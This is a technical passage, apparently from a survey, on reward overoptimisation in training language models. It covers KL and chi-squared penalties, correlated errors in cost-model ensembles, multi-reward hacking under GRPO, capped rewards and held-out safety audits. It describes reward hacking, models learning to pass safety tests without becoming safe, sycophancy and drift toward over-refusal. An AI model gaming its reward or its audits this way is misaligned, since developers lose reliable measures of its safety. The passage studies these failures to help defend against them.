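where μ is the trained policy's occupancy measure, μ₀ is the base policy's, and the average is over what the trained policy does. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

with each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If r = 0.8, the proxy has gained 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the right-hand side is negative and the formula guarantees no improvement. To make the right-hand side large, they subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward during training.

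Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one, while KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. Both weight each reply by how often the new model gives it. Before weighting, a reply that becomes a thousand times more common adds about 1,000 to chi-squared and 6.9 to KL. Across the three rows of the catastrophic Goodhart table, KL falls from 0.15 to 0.00003, but chi-squared rises from about 100,000 to about a billion.

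The formula also works well on the example of missed harm. Suppose a safe reply is worth 0 and a harmful one is worth −8, the same score a harmful reply gets when it is caught. The correlation between measured and true value is then 0.991, and the formula gives an upper limit on harm at each weight on the KL term.

| Weight on KL (β) | KL | χ² | Upper limit on harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
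| 1 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 3.3 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.25 | 4.8 | 589 | 77% | 77% |

A developer with these numbers would know to stop well before the last row. But the calculation requires the correlation r, which in this example differs from 1 only because 0.1% of replies are harmful but missed. A developer who labelled 1,000 replies would have a 37% chance of finding none of the harmful ones that were missed. The estimate of r would then be exactly 1, and the recommended penalty, which is proportional to √(1 − r²), would be zero.

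Measuring occupancy instead of individual actions matters when a model acts over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a controller that gives insulin to diabetic patients, using a proxy reward that overweighted the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy action by action, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, in general, almost all penalties on per-action differences fail to guarantee a lower limit on the true reward. The two measures are identical for a chatbot that writes a single reply, if the whole reply is treated as one action, but they differ in longer conversations and agentic tasks.

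In the insulin simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Training without a penalty lowered it to −599, a per-action KL penalty left it at −73.4, and a χ² penalty on occupancy raised it to −47.6. The two penalties differed much less in an RLHF experiment that used a large reward model as the true reward. The original model scored 16.37, and training gave 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ². The KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across five runs, so χ² may have no real advantage there. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method at its best penalty weight, which a developer could not identify without the true reward.

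The guarantee also requires both rewards to have finite variance under the base policy, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack, and the trained policy to do only things that the base policy could also have done. In multi-step tasks, developers can't calculate χ² directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The guarantee is relative to the base policy, so it offers little protection if the original model is as unsafe as Alpaca-7B.

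## Combining several safety signals

A second safety signal helps only if it catches harm that the first one misses. In the earlier example, the cost model missed a few harmful replies, and strong optimisation made those replies dominate the assistant's output. Whether a second cost model prevents this depends on how often the two miss the same harmful replies.

### Adding a second cost model

In that example, 10% of the original model's replies were harmful, and the cost model missed 1% of those. Harmful replies earned 2 extra points of reward, and caught ones lost 10. Suppose the developer adds a second cost model that also misses 1% of harmful replies, and subtracts 10 points from any reply that either model catches. If the misses are independent, both models miss only 1% of 1% of the harmful replies, which is 0.001% of all replies. At β = 0.25, the share of the trained model's replies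 that are harmful drops from 77% to 3.2%.

This protection fails under stronger optimisation. At β = 0.125, training makes the replies that both models miss about 9 million times more common relative to safe ones, and true harm reaches 99%. A third independent cost model would reduce true harm to 50%. Each additional independent model divides the share of missed replies by 100, but halving β squares the factor by which training increases them relative to safe replies.

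If both models miss exactly the same replies, the second one changes nothing. The table also includes two cases in between.

| Correlation between the two models' misses | Replies harmful and missed by both | True harm at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 3.2% |
| 0.09 | 0.01% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.06% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 77% |

If two safety signals each miss 1% of harmful cases and their misses are independent, both miss the same case 0.01% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.09 between their misses raises that rate tenfold, to about 0.1%, so the correlation accounts for most of the harm that gets past both signals.

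The rule for combining the scores matters too. Suppose a harmful reply earns a 2-point bonus, and ten cost models each contribute a tenth of a 10-point penalty. If only one model flags the reply, it loses 1 point and still gains 1 overall, so training makes that kind of reply more common. Subtracting all 10 points whenever any model flags a reply would prevent this, but it would increase false alarms. If each model independently flags 2% of harmless replies, at least one of the ten will flag about 18% of them.

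### The effective number of scorers

A group of scorers that all measure the same thing is an ensemble. The usual way to combine their scores is to average them. If each scorer's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two scorers' errors is ρ, the error of the average has variance σ²/J_eff, where

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

and J is now the number of scorers. J_eff is the effective number of scorers, meaning how many independent ones would give an equally accurate average. When ρ = 0, it equals J. When ρ = 0.6, five scorers count as 1.47 and fifty count as 1.64. No number of scorers with that correlation can count as more than 1/ρ, or 1.67.

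Measured correlations between language models' errors are high enough to matter when combining safety signals. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models as judges on items with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. About half of these unanimous errors came from choosing the label "contradiction" too readily, which suggests that the errors reflected a shared bias rather than only the difficulty of the items.

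The effective number describes the accuracy of an average, but it does not determine how often every scorer fails at once. Suppose three cost models each miss 1% of harmful replies, and any two of them share misses on 0.1%. If every pair shares the same misses, all three models miss the same 0.1% of harmful replies. If each pair shares different misses, every harmful reply is caught by at least one model. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, but true harm at β = 0.25 is 25% in the first and almost zero in the second.

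### Errors that all the scorers share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the part of an error that averaging removes from the part that it leaves. In the simplest version of their model, scorer j gives a reply the score

score = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the reply's true quality, c is an error that every scorer makes on that reply, and uⱼ is an error specific to scorer j. The shared part c is the common-mode error. Averaging J scores leaves an error with variance

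Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Suppose each scorer's error is the sum of a shared part c, with variance 0.6, and an independent part u, with variance 0.4. A single scorer's error then has variance 1, the average error of five scorers has variance 0.68, and the average error of fifty has variance 0.608. Adding more scorers of the same kind can never bring the variance below 0.6.

Developers sometimes treat disagreement within an ensemble as a warning that its score is unreliable. In this model, the expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, is

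Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

Disagreement among the five scorers is 0.32. It would stay the same if the variance of their shared error doubled, because that error moves all the scores together. The average can therefore be accurate even when the scorers disagree widely, or badly wrong when they agree closely.

Better analysis of the scores cannot solve this problem. Suppose five cost models all give a reply a harm score of −3. The reply's true harm might be −3, with every model correct, or +5, with every model too low by 8. The five scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic calculated from them is also the same. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that detecting a common-mode error requires either an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the errors.

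Random mistakes in the outside measure look exactly like common-mode errors. A researcher estimates each scorer's error by subtracting the outside measure from its score, so any mistake in that measure appears in every estimated error at once. Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four reward models counted as only about 1.5 scorers, but they used another learned judge as the outside measure. Some of the shared error may have come from that judge, in which case the panel's true effective number was higher than 1.5.

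### How much a search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab also calculate how far best-of-n can exploit an ensemble. If an error common to all n candidates is set aside, because it cannot change which candidate wins, the winner's average score exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

√(2v·ln n)

where v, for normally distributed errors, is the variance of the ensemble's error, σ²/J_eff. The table gives this bound for σ = 1.

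| Ensemble | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 3.03 | 4.29 |
| Five scorers, correlation 0.6 | 2.50 | 3.54 |
| Fifty scorers, correlation 0.6 | 2.37 | 3.35 |
| Five independent scorers | 1.36 | 1.92 |

The bound grows slowly with the size of the search, but a correlated ensemble has only a small advantage over a single scorer, so a moderately larger search cancels it. Five scorers with a correlation of 0.6 have the same bound at about 870 candidates as one scorer has at 100. Five independent scorers would reach that bound only at 10 billion candidates. In general, an ensemble searching over n^J_eff candidates has the same bound as a single scorer searching over n, where J_eff is the effective number of independent scorers.

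These figures are upper limits, and the real overstatement may be much smaller. The proof also assumes light-tailed errors, so it does not cover the heavy-tailed errors that make a KL penalty fail. It covers a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors continue to meet the same conditions as the search proceeds. Afrin and Shihab note that this requirement can fail when training changes the model itself.

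A very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school maths test problems, which have exact answers, and five judges scored the solutions. At least one solution was correct for 36.7% of the problems, but choosing the one with the highest average score gave a correct answer for only 10%. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the typical single judge, and using all five also clearly reduced the overstatement of scores. Taking the lowest of the five scores, penalising disagreement or weighting the judges by their error correlations did not measurably improve on the plain average.

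### Early experiments with ensembles

The first experiments on language models were more encouraging. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the gold-score design with ensembles of five reward models. All five learned from the same data, but each started with different random values in its scoring layer and saw the data in a different order. The researchers compared three ways to combine the scores:

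- **Mean:** the average of the five.
- **Worst case:** the least favourable of the five.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average, made less favourable by a multiple of the variance between the scores.

The least favourable value of a harm score is the highest one. Suppose five cost models give a reply scores of −2, −2, −2, −2 and 3, where anything above zero counts as harmful. The mean is −1, so the reply passes if the scores are averaged. The worst-case rule uses the highest score, 3. The uncertainty-weighted rule adds a multiple of the variance to the mean. The variance is 4, so a weight of 0.5 gives −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. Both cautious rules classify the reply as harmful, even though only one model scored it above zero.

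In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation. Using the mean did lead to it when a quarter of the preference labels were reversed to imitate disagreement between human annotators. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2 to eliminate it and lost considerable performance.

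Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. To examine where an ensemble's variety comes from, they also pretrained five language models on general text at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each into five reward models on preference data, using different random seeds. The 25 reward models at each size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but they diverged under optimisation. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 replies, they disagreed more than half the time.

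Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task with best-of-n, a larger reward model scored the output chosen by a single reward model higher than the unoptimised output 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Coste and colleagues gave all the members of an ensemble the same pretraining, so their results may understate how well a more varied ensemble would work.

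But some faults appeared in every member of the ensemble, including those pretrained separately. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble scored their quality. When it scored their factual accuracy, they became shorter and included fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. This last failure resembles over-refusal, and combining several scorers did not prevent it.

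The two papers probably disagree partly because they judged their results differently. Coste and colleagues used one gold model both to supply the preferences and to score the outcome. That model had learned from human preferences, so if it gave higher scores to lists or length, more of either would have counted as an improvement and not as overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the trained models' output with the human preference data. They found that training had greatly amplified slight preferences for longer summaries and for copying from the source.

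Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles signal uncertainty about replies near the boundary between good and bad, but not about replies far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how badly one reward model extrapolates. It agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons between replies that resembled its training data. Agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above chance, for replies containing at least one word or word fragment that was effectively impossible at that point given the training data. As training continued, the language model wrote more of these unfamiliar replies. The experiment explains why every member of an ensemble may be unreliable on such replies, but it does not show that the members make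 the same mistakes.

### Four evaluators, one collapse

More recently, Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used evaluators from different model families to train a language model on school maths problems without giving it the correct answers. An evaluator model read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the model evaluated its own work, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the true answers.

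When training continued well past that point, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic and filled with assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with any claim in a text.

Averaging the rewards from four evaluators (the model being trained, plus frozen copies of Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models) made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The trained model found templates that earned high rewards from most of the evaluators, even though the solutions were wrong.

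Averaging logarithms penalizes a single very low score heavily, which makes this result more striking. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for a template and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average reward is −1.16. An honest solution for which all four give "Yes" a probability of 0.7 would earn more, at −0.36. To raise the reward as far as it did, the model probably had to find text for which none of the evaluators gave "Yes" a very low probability.

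The experiment does not show how strongly the evaluators' errors correlated before training. One of the four evaluators changed as the model changed, so only three were fully independent. Even so, the evaluators came from different developers, and optimisation still exploited their shared bias towards confident language. Showing the evaluator the true answer on as few as 1% of prompts largely prevented the collapse, whereas adding evaluators did not.

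### When one signal is easier to satisfy

Ensembles combine several measurements of the same quality. A developer can also combine signals for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which helps address harms that a single score doesn't measure. However, training may then improve whichever signal is easiest to improve and neglect the others.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse this in a model with two signals, each worth 0 or 1. The primary signal might be whether an answer is correct, and the auxiliary signal whether it is short. For a given prompt, the language model can follow one of two strategies, or a third that never earns anything:

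- **Easy strategy:** it always earns the auxiliary point, and earns the primary point as well with probability η.
- **Hard strategy:** it earns both points with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the primary point alone with probability s and nothing with probability 1 − s.

A rule for combining the signals is symmetric if swapping them never changes the result, as with a plain sum or average. Let f(1, 0) be the reward for satisfying one signal and f(0, 0) the reward for satisfying neither. The expected reward of the easy strategy exceeds that of the hard one by

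(1 − η)(1 − s)·(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0))

which is positive whenever η and s are both below 1.

Suppose η = 0.1, s = 0.9 and the reward is the average of the two signals. The easy strategy earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The hard strategy earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.505. Training therefore favours the easy strategy, even though it gives a correct answer 10% of the time and the hard strategy does so 91% of the time.

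The theorem concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm that samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Li and colleagues prove that under any symmetric rule that rewards satisfying one signal more than satisfying neither, the probability of the easy strategy goes to 1, even if the model starts out strongly favouring the hard one. The proof uses the average effect of each training step in this simplified setting and leaves out the randomness of a real run.

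This can happen even if neither signal is faulty. It counts as reward hacking only if the developer values the primary signal enough more than the other one. If the developer's true weights on the two signals are w_P and w_A, with w_P the larger, the condition is s·w_P > w_A. For a developer who valued brevity as much as correctness, the same behavior would be the best available result.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

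Giving the auxiliary signal less weight may not reduce its influence under GRPO, because the standard version subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight wrong answers to a problem, and two of them are short. If brevity is worth 0.5 points, each short answer gets a training signal of 1.73. If brevity is worth 0.1 points, the signal is still 1.73, because the reward, the average and the standard deviation all shrink by the same factor.

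The same arithmetic applies to a penalty coefficient. If all the replies in a prompt's group earn the same reward R, dividing R − λC by its standard deviation removes λ, so training penalizes measured harm as strongly at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 10. The coefficient affects only prompts where the rewards differ.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave models a point for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the true answers were negative. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for this loophole, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to solve the problems, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers almost every time. A fixed penalty coefficient can likewise work for one model and fail for another.

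### Gating one signal on another

Li and colleagues propose to give credit for the auxiliary signal only when the reply satisfies the primary one, which they call the anchor. With a gating weight of g, the reward is

P·(1 + gA)/(1 + g)

where P is the primary signal and A the auxiliary one. With g = 1, a reply earns 1 for satisfying both signals, 0.5 for the primary signal alone, and 0 for the auxiliary signal alone or for neither. In the example above, the easy strategy now earns 0.1 and the hard strategy still earns 0.505. A second theorem states that for any positive g, the model converges to the hard strategy from any starting point, provided that this strategy has some chance of success.

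The researchers tested the gate on maths problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for an answer shorter than 200 tokens (words or word fragments). The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The second column shows pass@4, the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
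| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum of the two signals | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Lower of the two signals | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

With a sum that rewarded correctness and brevity equally, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess of about 9 tokens. The gate kept most of the accuracy of correctness-only training and made the answers 44% shorter. It also produced the most answers that were both correct and short.

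The rule that takes the lower of the two signals failed even though it gives no credit for brevity alone. It gives no credit for a long correct solution either, so a lucky guess was probably the easiest way to earn any reward. When both signals are either 0 or 1, this rule is the same as multiplying them, which is how OpenAI combined safety and helpfulness in safe-completions. OpenAI's scores could fall between 0 and 1, so partial success still earned some reward, and its results show no comparable collapse.

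Programming tasks showed a similar pattern. When the auxiliary signal rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, pass@4 for the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.350 with equal weights and 0.595 with the gate, compared with 0.593 for correctness alone. When the signal rewarded programs that stopped within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, pass@4 was 0.108 with equal weights and 0.585 with the gate.

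Someone still has to choose the anchor. The paper's procedure trains the model briefly on each signal alone and picks the signal that moves it least from its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence per token. The idea is that a shortcut, such as giving the same bare answer every time, is usually far from anything the original model would write. On the maths tasks, the auxiliary signals moved the models between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, so the procedure picked correctness, which was the right choice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement does not guarantee that a signal reflects what the developer wants.

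### From brevity to refusal

The tests used brevity, speed and deliberately planted loopholes as auxiliary signals, so applying the theorem to refusal is an inference. It is plausible because harmlessness, like brevity, is easy to satisfy. A refusal satisfies a harmlessness signal almost every time, whereas a useful answer to a delicate question might be scored as unhelpful or harmful. Under a symmetric rule, the theorem would then imply that refusal comes to dominate, even if both signals were accurate.

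The gate is harder to transfer to safety because a refusal easily satisfies the signal that deserves priority, whereas in the maths experiments that signal was the difficult one. Suppose the developer makes harmlessness the anchor, with g = 1, so that a harmful reply earns 0, a refusal earns 0.5, and a reply that is both safe and helpful earns 1. If 90% of attempts to help are safe, and 80% of the safe attempts are helpful, trying to help earns 0.81 on average, and training favours it over refusal. If only half of the attempts are safe, and 80% of those are still helpful, the average falls to 0.45, and training favours refusal.

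Gating on harmlessness would therefore remove any credit for a helpful but dangerous answer, but it would still encourage refusal on prompts that are difficult for the model. Making helpfulness the anchor would reverse the problem, since a refusal would score 0 and a helpful but harmful reply would score 0.5. Li and colleagues leave cases with several primary signals to future work, and an assistant that must be both safe and useful may be one.

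### Capping each score

Another approach keeps the signals separate and stops optimizing each one when it no longer tracks true quality. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the value at which this happens the score's proxy point. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two scores. One measured how similar the model's reply was to a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold score was an average of several other measures of language quality and variety.

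Training on either score alone made the gold score rise and then fall, which gave a proxy point for each. These points were not the best targets for training on both scores together, because the scores are correlated and improving one also changes the other. The researchers therefore recorded both scores and the gold score over several training runs, fitted a smooth surface to the results, and took the pair of values where the surface was highest. Training towards this pair worked better than training towards the two separate proxy points.

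They gave each score its own Lagrange multiplier so that training would reach the targets without passing them. The main objective was to stay close to the original model in KL divergence, and the constraints required each score to equal its proxy point. If a score is below its target, its multiplier rises and training pushes the score up. If the score passes its target, the multiplier falls and eventually becomes negative, which is possible because the constraints are equalities. Training then pushes the score back down, whereas an ordinary reward weight would keep pushing it up.

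This version had the best gold score at the end of training, slightly ahead of one that required each score only to reach its target. Both did better than a fixed weighted sum, even though the researchers allowed ten runs for choosing its weights. The method's gold score also held up better than the weighted sum's when training lasted three times as long. Setting both targets 10% too high or 10% too low reduced the gold score. The most literal version of a cap, which maximised the weighted sum while forbidding either score to pass its proxy point, was less successful, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

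For a harm score, where lower is better, the equivalent of a cap is a floor. The constraint level d limits how high average measured harm can rise. A floor would stop training from lowering the score once lower scores no longer meant less harm. Safe RLHF has no such floor, and in experiments by Peng and colleagues it lowered the average harm score, which it calls cost, far below d.

Fitting a surface requires several complete training runs. To avoid this, Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the targets within a single run, using the Nelder–Mead method, which needs only the values of a function and not its slope. With two scores, the procedure is:

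1. Start with three pairs of targets, which form a triangle.
2. Train the model to reach each pair and measure the gold score there.
3. Replace the worst pair with a new one, usually on the opposite side of the triangle.
4. Repeat, so that the triangle moves towards better targets and shrinks around them.

One such run gave strong results with much less total computation than the methods that needed several runs. In some cases the search settled on a good pair of targets but not the best one. The range of sensible targets was also small, so the starting triangle may already have included a reasonable pair. The researchers say the method needs testing with more than two scores.

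Every version needs some access to the gold score. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest pausing training occasionally to ask human evaluators, which might be practical for general quality but would be difficult for rare harms, because most samples would contain no harmful replies. Each target also applies to an average, so it has the same loophole as a limit on average harm. Dai, Chen and colleagues object that a cap on the score ignores whether a reply resembles the reward model's training data, so it can hold the model back where the score is still reliable.

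Li and colleagues included an adaptation of this method in their maths experiments, and it collapsed like the other combinations, with a pass@4 of 0.222 when the second signal was brevity. This shows that separate multipliers alone do not stop an easy signal from displacing a harder one. It does not show that well-placed caps fail, because these signals were worth 0 or 1, while Moskovitz and colleagues located proxy points for graded scores.

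## Audits kept out of the training objective

Training can exploit any signal that a developer adds to the objective. A held-out audit avoids this because the developer runs it on the trained model and never feeds the results back as a training signal. The same test can be far more useful as an audit than as a penalty, even if its initial error rate is identical in both roles.

### Discarding a model or training it to pass

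Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, of which 10% would produce a safe model, meaning one that meets the safety requirement. The developer also has a test that 90% of safe models pass and 90% of unsafe models fail. Out of 1,000 models trained on ideas picked at random, 100 are safe and 900 are not. Of these, 90 safe models and 90 unsafe ones pass the test. If the developer discards every model that fails, half of those left are safe. Since 18% of models pass, it takes between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes.

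Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test and trains all 1,000 models until they pass. About 100 of them are safe, the same 10% as with no test.

That second figure rests on an assumption about how training works. Each unsafe model that fails the test must be a small change of weights away from an unsafe model that passes, so that training reaches the disguise before it reaches a real improvement. A chat assistant might learn to avoid the words that the test looks for, for example. The 50% needs no such assumption, because discarding a model doesn't alter the ones that remain. It follows from Bayes' rule:

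odds of safe after a pass = odds of safe before × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)

The odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio of pass rates is 9, so the odds after it are even.

An audit can't do much when safe models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are safe and a safe model is only twice as likely to pass as an unsafe one, 2% of the models that pass are safe. Several weak tests could add up to a strong one. With six independent tests, each passed by 80% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones, 39% of the models that pass all six would be safe, but only about one model in 150 would pass them all. Independence is also as hard to arrange for audits as for cost models.

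The ideas also have to be independent. They may well succeed or fail together, since the same community thought of them and most involve the same kind of model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work, and otherwise none do. The average is still 10%. If 20% of the ideas work, 69% of passing models are safe. If none do, a developer who keeps training until something passes eventually lets an unsafe model through. Overall, the developer gets a safe model only about 35% of the time. A long run of failures makes it more likely that none of the ideas work, which is a reason to distrust the first model that passes.

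### When training on the test is the better choice

Bayes' rule does not imply that a developer should always hold a test back. Training on the test makes it less informative, but it might also increase the share of models that are safe. If that share rose from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than with the audit's 50%, even if every model then passed and the test no longer provided any information.

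Pressure to pass a test could most plausibly improve a model's real behaviour early in training, when the model may be too weak to game the test. That improvement might persist as the model becomes more capable. The same pressure applied late might teach a capable model only to pass. When Lee and colleagues trained against the Jev safety judge, harm that the judge missed also fell, which shows that training against a test can improve real behaviour. However, their reward gave no credit for helping with harmful requests.

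A developer who can afford only one training run can't discard it, so the chance that the first attempt is safe matters more than the accuracy of the test. Some tests also do harm when used as penalties. For example, a penalty for admitting mistakes would count against an honest model with a few small faults but not against a dishonest model that admits nothing.

These are good objections to a blanket rule, but the developer's choice depends on how far training on the test raised the share of safe models, and the test can no longer measure that. A developer who trains on one test therefore needs another that was kept out of training.

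A good audit is more useful for choosing training methods than for rejecting finished models. A developer can run it on cheap trial models, learn which training methods produce failures, and drop those methods before the expensive run. But the audit's results then influence what the developer trains next, and if this goes on for long enough, the audit starts to become less reliable at detecting failures.

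### How reuse wears out an audit

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests 50 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) on the same 200 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest harmful replies. Every checkpoint has a true harmful-reply rate of 10%, so each gives 20 harmful replies on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. If the checkpoints' results are independent, the lowest of the 50 counts is about 11. The chosen checkpoint therefore appears to have a rate of 5.5%, although its true rate is 10%.

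If the developer will release a model that fails at most 7% of the prompts, each of these checkpoints has a 9% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of the 50 passes is 99% if their results are independent. In practice the chance is lower, because checkpoints from one run tend to fail on the same prompts.

Choosing the model with the best audit score is another case of best-of-n selection, but it selects among models instead of replies and favors sampling luck instead of a cost model's mistakes. It distorts the audit much less than training on it would, because the developer chooses among 50 finished models, whereas training would adjust every weight to improve the score. A larger audit also reduces the effect of luck. With 2,000 prompts, the best of the 50 would appear to fail about 8.5% of the time.

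The simplest remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint on a fresh set of prompts. Those prompts played no part in the choice, so the expected result is the true 10%, give or take about 2 percentage points with 200 prompts. But if the developer dislikes the result and goes back for another checkpoint, the second set has also influenced the choice, and its results start to become less reliable, as they did with the first set.

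In 2015 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to make one held-out set last longer, which they called the reusable holdout. Applied to an audit, it works roughly as follows:

1. Measure the failure rate on an open set of prompts, which the developer may study freely, and on a hidden set.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, report only the rate from the open set. Random noise blurs the threshold.
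3. If they differ by more, report the rate from the hidden set with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Retire the hidden set when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of 3 points, a checkpoint chosen for its 5.5% on the open set would usually be caught, because its result on the hidden set would be about 10%. As long as the two sets agree, the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden prompts and so can't fit anything to them. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions a developer can safely check against a hidden set grows exponentially with the set's size, provided that few of the questions reveal a discrepancy. In a simulation with random labels, where no classifier could beat 50%, ordinary reuse of the hidden set made a classifier look well above chance, while their method estimated its accuracy at about 50%.

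The method suits large audits. With only 200 prompts in each set, sampling error alone makes two unbiased estimates of a 10% rate differ by about 3 percentage points, and false alarms would soon use up the budget. The method protects only against errors caused by chance in the choice of prompts. If the prompts are unlike what users will send, or the judge marks replies incorrectly, the hidden set repeats the same error every time.

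### A judge that shares the training score's errors

Most audits of language models rely on another model to judge the replies, and keeping that judge out of training doesn't stop it from making the same mistakes as the cost model. Afrin and Shihab point to evidence that language models favour their own outputs and that models from the same family tend to judge alike. If the cost model scores dangerous instructions as harmless when they are calmly worded, training will teach the assistant to write them that way, and a judge that makes the same mistake will pass them.

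In the opening example, the test wrongly passed 10% of unsafe models. Suppose instead that most of the unsafe models that survive training have faults the cost model missed, and that the judge misses 80% of those. Then only 11% of the models that pass the audit are safe, compared with 10% before the audit.

A developer would therefore like to know how large the training score's errors are, without taking the judge's word for it. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures of quality, which they call anchors. Let e be the error in the training score, and η₁ and η₂ (the Greek letter eta) the errors in the two anchors. Subtracting an anchor from the training score removes the true quality and leaves e − η₁ or e − η₂. The variance of either difference is too large, since it includes the anchor's own mistakes. If all three errors are independent, the covariance between the two differences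 is not:

Cov(e − η₁, e − η₂) = Var(e)

If Var(e) is 0.5 and each anchor's error has a variance of 0.3, one anchor alone would give an estimate of 0.8. The covariance would give 0.5, because the anchors' errors are uncorrelated and so add nothing to it.

To use this on real replies, the developer draws two replies to each prompt and takes the difference between them, which removes any error that affects every reply to that prompt equally. The developer then multiplies together the differences from the two anchors, averages the products over many prompts and halves the result.

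The correction assumes that the training score and the two anchors have independent errors, and it fails in the case that matters most for safety, when all three share an error. Suppose 0.3 of the training score's variance of 0.5 comes from an error that both anchors also make. That error cancels out of both differences between the training score and the anchors, so the covariance of the differences is 0.2, and the correction makes the training score look better than it is. If only the two anchors share an error, the estimate of the training score's variance is too high instead. Afrin and Shihab say that the method is most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a learned judge.

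In simulations that met the conditions, the corrected estimate came within 0.002 of the true value at every level of noise. For a test on real data, the researchers took school maths problems and used exact answer checking as one anchor and a reward model as the other. They calculated an upper bound on the error variance from 80 pairs of replies, but the bound was uninformative in all 855 settings they tried. The estimates were small, with a median of 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

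The rankings of two held-out judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on the maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to prefer opposite replies. Harm in a chat assistant is closer to the open-ended case, and no exact check for it exists. Human labels are the most likely second check, though annotators can miss the same harms as a cost model that learned from people like them.

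### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that checks outside training can fail when they test for the wrong things. According to OpenAI's May 2025 account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable replies.

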